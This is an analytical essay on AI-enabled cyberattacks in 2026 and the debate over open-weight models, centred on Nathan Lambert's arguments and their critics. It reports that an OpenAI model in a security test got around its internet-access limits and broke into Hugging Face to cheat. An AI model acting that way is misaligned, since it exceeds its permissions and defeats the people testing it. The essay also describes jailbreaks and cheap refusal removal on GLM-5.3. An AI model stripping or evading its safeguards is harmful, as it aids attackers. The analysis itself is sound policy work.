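Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) links to services that offer open-weight models with their refusals already removed, so users don't have to remove them themselves.

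A more lasting limit is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October as the successor to Kimi K3. Removing cyberattack material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

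Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model's, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why something crashes. Moonshot could not remove those skills without making the model worse for its customers.

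The result comes from a single test. The scores are near the top of its scale, where a small drop can hide a bigger loss on the hardest tasks, so filtering might have had a larger effect than the scores show. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material. A better experiment would do this and measure how quickly, and at what cost, the model regained the lost 9.5 points.

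For now, filtering looks like a way to slow down less capable attackers. Shortly before the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro were due, Ament and colleagues noted that early results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work in the Firefox study. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro is more dangerous even with filtering than the unfiltered GLM-5.3, which was already available.

### Between a working exploit and harm

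Finding a flaw and building an exploit are only part of an attack. Lambert points out that to use Epoch's exploit, an attacker would have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it. Anthropic's study of patches lists other steps, including finding targets and avoiding detection. It also says that writing the exploit used to be the step most limited by a shortage of experts, so a cheap model could make a big difference to attackers who already have everything else.

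Many criminals buy the skills and access they lack from other criminals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a trade that includes access brokers, who sell ways into other people's networks, and specialists in moving money. Saxe thinks no single task holds most of these criminals back. If that is right, a model that only wrote better exploits would change little for them, but one that helped with many tasks could change a great deal.

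The British institute's ranges come closer to testing that wider ability, because a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps. But the model starts with access to the network. The ranges also have a built-in route to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Real attackers in October had to deal with the stages that these tests leave out. The firewall attacker first had to pick suitable targets, and the Binance thieves got access through a fake job interview. A better exploit would not have helped the thieves keep the money that Binance and its partners later froze or intercepted.

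## Nathan Lambert's argument about open models, and the replies

Nathan Lambert's argument is about what happened once anybody could download an open-weight model, rather than what such a model can do in researchers' tests such as Epoch's. Lambert is an AI researcher who helped build OLMo, a family of models published with their weights, training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, the slides for a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard on 22 October, Lambert (2026) explains that he builds open models partly because he thinks openness makes AI safer in the long run. He therefore has a stake in the debate, as do the companies that sell closed models.

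### Lambert's position before October

Lambert first wrote about this in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Others were arguing that the world's software would not be ready in time for an open-weight version. Lambert replied that similar alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. But he found this one harder to dismiss because computer systems were obviously weak, and he conceded that cyber abuse might make releasing the strongest open-weight models "morally grey".

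Lambert based part of his reassurance on the cost of running such a model. He guessed that one like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which meant far fewer people could run it than download it. He also called the delay of six to 18 months between closed models and their open equivalents "a total blessing".

Neither reassurance held up well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. Its weights came out less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. However, Lambert counted the delay from when a closed lab first has a capability, and Anthropic presumably had Mythos before April, so the gap by his measure may barely have reached six months.

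In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared that open models would be restricted next. This is why Lambert cares so much about how warnings are worded. He thinks exaggerated warnings led the federal government to see Mythos as a cyber weapon.

### The claim that an open Mythos would have been fine

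Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates Lambert's post *The cyber risk discourse is broken* to 6 October, two weeks before the PHP leak. Its best-known passage makes an argument in three steps:

1. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that Mythos set.
2. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed.
3. So if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

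Although Lambert used the word "fine", he expected a clear increase in incidents. He thought it would look like an acceleration and not a step change in risk. Suppose a country has 100 serious break-ins a month and the number grows by 2% a month. A rise in the growth rate to 5% would be an acceleration. A step change would be a lasting jump to 400 the following month, or attackers starting to cut off the power in a country where nobody had done so before. An acceleration can still do great harm, since at 5% growth the monthly number would pass 400 in about two and a half years, but it gives people time to respond.

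Anthropic's tests lend the first step some support. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos, as Blanco reports.

The second step relies on less than six weeks of evidence. The Binance thieves first reached an engineer in June and took the money at the end of October. A gang that started work with GLM-5.3 on the day of its release and moved at the same pace would not have been noticed until about January. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert accepted some of this, writing that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

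The third step is the weakest, because defenders had more time to prepare by August than they'd had in April. Anthropic's restricted release let selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. UK AISI also treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to act. If Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April, attackers could have searched the same software before defenders had done any of that work. So the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may show that the head start was useful, which is close to the opposite of Lambert's conclusion.

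One difference between the two models favours Lambert. Mythos would have been much more expensive to run than GLM-5.3, if his guess about its size was roughly right. A successful ransomware gang could perhaps have paid $10,000 a day, but most petty criminals could not have. Defenders everywhere would also have had the model, including the many that Anthropic left out. Nobody can say how these effects would have balanced out, and the release of a smaller model five months later doesn't settle the question.

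### What the April warnings said

Lambert wrote that the people warning about open-weight models had "effectively" made a falsifiable prediction that current ones would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a scale not seen before. Critics replied that nobody had forecast a true disaster. In his essay of 30 October, Lambert answered with three quotations from April.

The first came from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on reducing global risks. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Wiblin called Mythos the first AI model that would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert quotes him fairly. An open-weight release would have put the model in those hands, so Wiblin did contradict the claim that such a release would have been fine. But he was talking about April. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* also records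 that maintainers had patched only about 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found by then, and that access was limited so that the rest could be repaired and people could eventually use the model safely. Wiblin made no forecast about a similar model released after months of repairs.

The second was Anthropic's statement that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". It gave no date or measure of severity. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* includes Anthropic's next sentence, which presents Project Glasswing as an urgent attempt to use the same capabilities for defence. Anthropic was therefore warning of a possible danger that it hoped to reduce. A calm autumn would not have proved the warning wrong, so it was too vague to test.

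The third warning came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. As Lambert quotes him, Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", which target flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and that "It would be chaos." Lambert left out some words between the two phrases, and they may have limited what "it" referred to. Lambert considered this the most reasonable of the three warnings, and wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products.

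That last remark was a little too narrow, even for October. Sites that closed while waiting for the PHP fix included a wiki that explains the webcomic xkcd, the art site Fur Affinity and the history site Damn Interesting, according to posts that Mowshowitz reproduces.

None of the three quotations contains the prediction that Lambert described. A better example comes from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. HumanxAI (2026) reports that Stamos told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up with the best closed ones at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang would be able to find and use new flaws without leaving traces for the police. The first prediction was roughly right, although if anything the open-weight models caught up a little sooner. There is no public evidence that the second came true, but evidence would be hard to find if the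 gangs left no traces.

### What Lambert kept and what he withdrew

Lambert was losing confidence before the essay. On 25 October, in a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models, and why cybersecurity experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts. They also linked to an update by the threat analyst John Hultquist. By their summary, Hultquist said that the PHP flaws had not caused a disaster yet.

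Five days later Lambert wrote that he "largely" stood by the October post but was nervous about it. He still thought the April warnings had been exaggerated. He answered the complaint that the warnings had been more careful than he suggested by arguing that how people hear a message matters more than its exact words. That is a fair point about public communication, but a poor defence of the charge that people made a prediction and got it wrong, which depends on their exact words.

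He largely retracted the word "fine". He wrote that he should have explained what he meant by it, and that he now expected the software industry to be forced to change how it works, at considerable expense. He thought "fine" still suited readers who already expect trouble from AI, but that for everybody else it "undersells" what is coming. He also gave more credit to people in the AI safety community who had spoken sensibly of a new period of instability.

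Lambert changed his description of the costs but kept his forecast that people would muddle through, and he did not return to the difference between April and August. He did offer a rough boundary between the two outcomes, one where technology companies have to work extra hard to keep people secure and one where "public infrastructure is actually going down".

Dutch citizens could not use DigiD in October because officials had switched it off as a precaution. Nobody had hacked it, but people who needed government services were no better off for that. October already counts against Lambert's view if closures like this qualify as infrastructure going down, but supports it fairly well if only successful attacks do.

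Lambert also admitted that he was no cyber expert, which made the news harder for him to interpret. He sensibly discounted the Binance theft as a sign of new harm because cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for years, and the later findings about the fake job interview support him. But he took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign of "the system working", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that companies such as Sygnia were turning victims away by then.

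### Whether open weights help defenders

Lambert said his real view was closer to the idea that open models "are providing balance" between attackers and defenders. Others have argued this in more detail, most often citing an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

CEPA's *Cybersecurity* recounts that in the summer an OpenAI model taking a security test got around the limits on its internet access and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help with its defence, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. It then turned to an open Chinese model, which helped. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called this "a clear example" of how open models make defence easier.

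The case does show a real problem. Investigating an attack often means examining malicious code and imitating the attacker, and a closed model may be unable to tell this from a real attack. The Internet Archive's staff may have had the same problem in October, since they used Claude to write fixes but ran simulated attacks with models on their own machines.

Defenders blocked by an unhelpful safeguard can use an open-weight model, but a developer could also verify them in advance and relax its safeguards for them. OpenAI does this in tiers, while Anthropic began with a small group. A Lawfare article calls the broader aim "differential access", or shaping who gets these capabilities so that defence gains more than offence. It also finds that neither company has a concrete plan for the organisations that need help most. A small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply for special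 access or run a large open-weight model, so for now it probably depends on the security companies it pays.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because otherwise only a few rich organisations would have the best tools. Hugging Face has a business reason to say so. The security researcher Joshua Saxe gives a fuller argument and concedes more to the other side. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, lists several advantages that defenders have:

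- There are many more of them than attackers, and they have more computing power.
- They control the software, so they can check it with AI before anybody else sees it.
- They have more to gain. A skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so a better tool adds little for that team, whereas defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt it.

Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years without transforming crime.

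The third advantage applies to the best attackers. Less skilled criminals who couldn't write an exploit themselves gain a great deal from a model that can, and they far outnumber the skilled ones. Motivation also doesn't guarantee that defenders act quickly. Companies had strong reasons to patch faster in 2025, but the median time to patch a critical bug rose.

Saxe sides with Lambert's opponents on who prefers which models. Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, because the developers watch for misuse and block it. Attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and then training it further on hacking. Removing the safety training is cheap. According to Blanco, Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals on their first attempt, for about $4,400 in computing. Elsewhere, Saxe lists ways attackers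 could use such models, including searching secretly for unknown flaws and running long romance and investment scams with little human help.

Saxe nevertheless wants American labs to release more open-weight models, and thinks policy should stop concentrating on keeping frontier models from attackers. The argument depends on attackers already having these capabilities, which would mean that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. It became stronger after GLM-5.3, but it applies less to the next, more capable model, which nobody can download yet.

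Theory does little to settle this disagreement. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

### Replies that expected worse

Mowshowitz published *The Hackening* on 23 October, between Lambert's two posts. He agreed that there had been no catastrophe but gave a different reason. He wrote that things could have gone very badly, as they could have with the Y2K bug if people had not worked to prevent it. That bug threatened older programs when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

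The comparison is a useful warning against judging a risk only by its outcome, but on its own it can excuse any failed forecast, since one can always credit the preparations. Systems that nobody prepared can show whether preparations made the difference. In October, millions of PHP installations remained potentially open to attack, yet the expected wave of website hacks did not come. The difficulty of building a reliable exploit explains this better than prompt patching does, which supports Lambert more than Mowshowitz.

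Mowshowitz's account of Chainguard is stronger evidence for his side. Chainguard asked its frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". If a request that basic can turn up a critical flaw, the skill needed to find one is less of a barrier to attackers than it used to be, although Chainguard's own tools and experts also helped.

By December Mowshowitz was writing about cryptography, where AI had produced results serious enough for American agencies to urge a rapid change of encryption methods. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that some future capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead. Lambert had also welcomed that lead in April. The two agree that it is valuable to have a delay before open models catch up, and disagree mainly about how much harm will follow when they do.

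Several writers preferred a comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic. Joshua Achiam wrote that it felt like "March 1, 2020 for Cyber". Nanos and colleagues discussed the comparison at greatest length, on 30 November. They recalled the weeks when officials had confirmed only hundreds of cases and most people still expected to attend weddings and basketball games. They think the public is making the same mistake about cybersecurity.

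The alarming number in early 2020 was Covid's growth rate, because each infected person infected several others. A software flaw doesn't spread like that, and a single patch can protect every machine that installs it. The comparison with Covid would be convincing if successful attacks were doubling every few weeks, but the available counts are too inconsistent to show this. The comparison also has little to do with open weights. Nanos and colleagues put most of the blame on the closed labs, writing that "The labs are creating the disease, and selling the vaccine." They expect those labs to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027.

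### Practitioners who trust established controls

Some security professionals had rejected talk of an apocalypse before either of Lambert's posts. Johnson (2026) quoted several of them on 17 September in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

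These experts were mostly discussing AI agents that escape from the companies running them, so their reassurance applies less to open-weight models. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, recommended that companies monitor their agents and restrict what they may do, but a criminal with a downloaded model will do neither. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that Anthropic's best models could not run in the wild because they need what are effectively supercomputers. Lambert had made a similar point in April, but GLM-5.3 is much smaller.

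Controls that protect the target are more relevant. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* argues that stolen passwords, old unpatched flaws and badly divided networks cause most organisations more trouble than new flaws found by AI. This fits the British agency's view in November that good practice would stop nearly everything it had seen. But organisations have known about these weaknesses for decades without fixing them, and a model that exploits them faster makes the delay more dangerous, even if it never finds anything new.

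### Which models the attackers used

PHP2Shell was the most famous event of the month, but it provides little evidence about open weights because defenders found the flaws with closed models. At most, it shows what an attacker with an equally good open-weight model might do. The GitLab flaws provide even less evidence because nobody has linked their discovery to AI.

The blogger J_mili made the opposite mistake, blaming Chinese open models for the attacks and even presuming, without evidence, that China had planned this all along.

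Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided more direct evidence in November, when it reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The use of open models is evidence against the idea that open weights have made little difference, and it fits Saxe's view of what attackers prefer. The use of resold access supports Lambert's argument, because attackers who can buy it would still have powerful models if nobody published any weights. The agency did not say how common each method was. Developers can also find and close the accounts used for resold access, which they can't do with a private copy of a model.

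According to Blanco, Lambert's evidence was that public reports of attacks mostly documented closed models. Those reports probably overrepresent closed models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their models and publish accounts of misuse. When somebody runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips, there may be no one to notice. Closed models would therefore dominate the reports even if most attackers used open ones.

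Attackers' own files avoid this bias, but the firewall attacker's mix of Claude Code and Chinese models doesn't favour either side.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

The table lists some findings that would help to decide between Lambert and the people who expect open-weight models to cause a step change.

| Evidence | Would support Lambert | Would support a step change |
| --- | --- | --- |
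| Files recovered from attackers | Open-weight models do minor jobs, or closed models do the same work | Private copies of open-weight models do work that the attackers could not do before |
| Severe incidents | They stay level while minor ones increase | They rise sharply, or attackers cause long failures of power, water or hospitals |
| Timing | Break-ins rise steadily through the year | Break-ins jump after the release of strong open-weight models, and not after closed ones |
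| Use by defenders | Organisations without special access repair flaws sooner by using open-weight models | Few such organisations use them, or closed models serve them just as well |

The evidence on severity tends to support Lambert so far, because Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level in October, though that is one company's data for one month. The timing of Japan's surge in reported breaches is more worrying, because it came about five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But ARTEX had become available in July and closed models had also improved, so nobody can attribute the surge to a single model.

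Whichever side turns out to be right, nobody can recall GLM-5.3. American limits on open models would not reach it either, and Lambert warned in April that such limits would lead another country to take over the field. The remaining question is how long developers should wait before publishing the weights of the next model. Z.ai waited two weeks so that chosen security partners could test GLM-5.3. Moonshot planned a similar interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Brand described such intervals as exclusive access for the model's developer. Companies typically take much longer than two weeks to patch a critical bug, so most would still be exposed when the weights were published, even if defenders found the right flaws on the first day.
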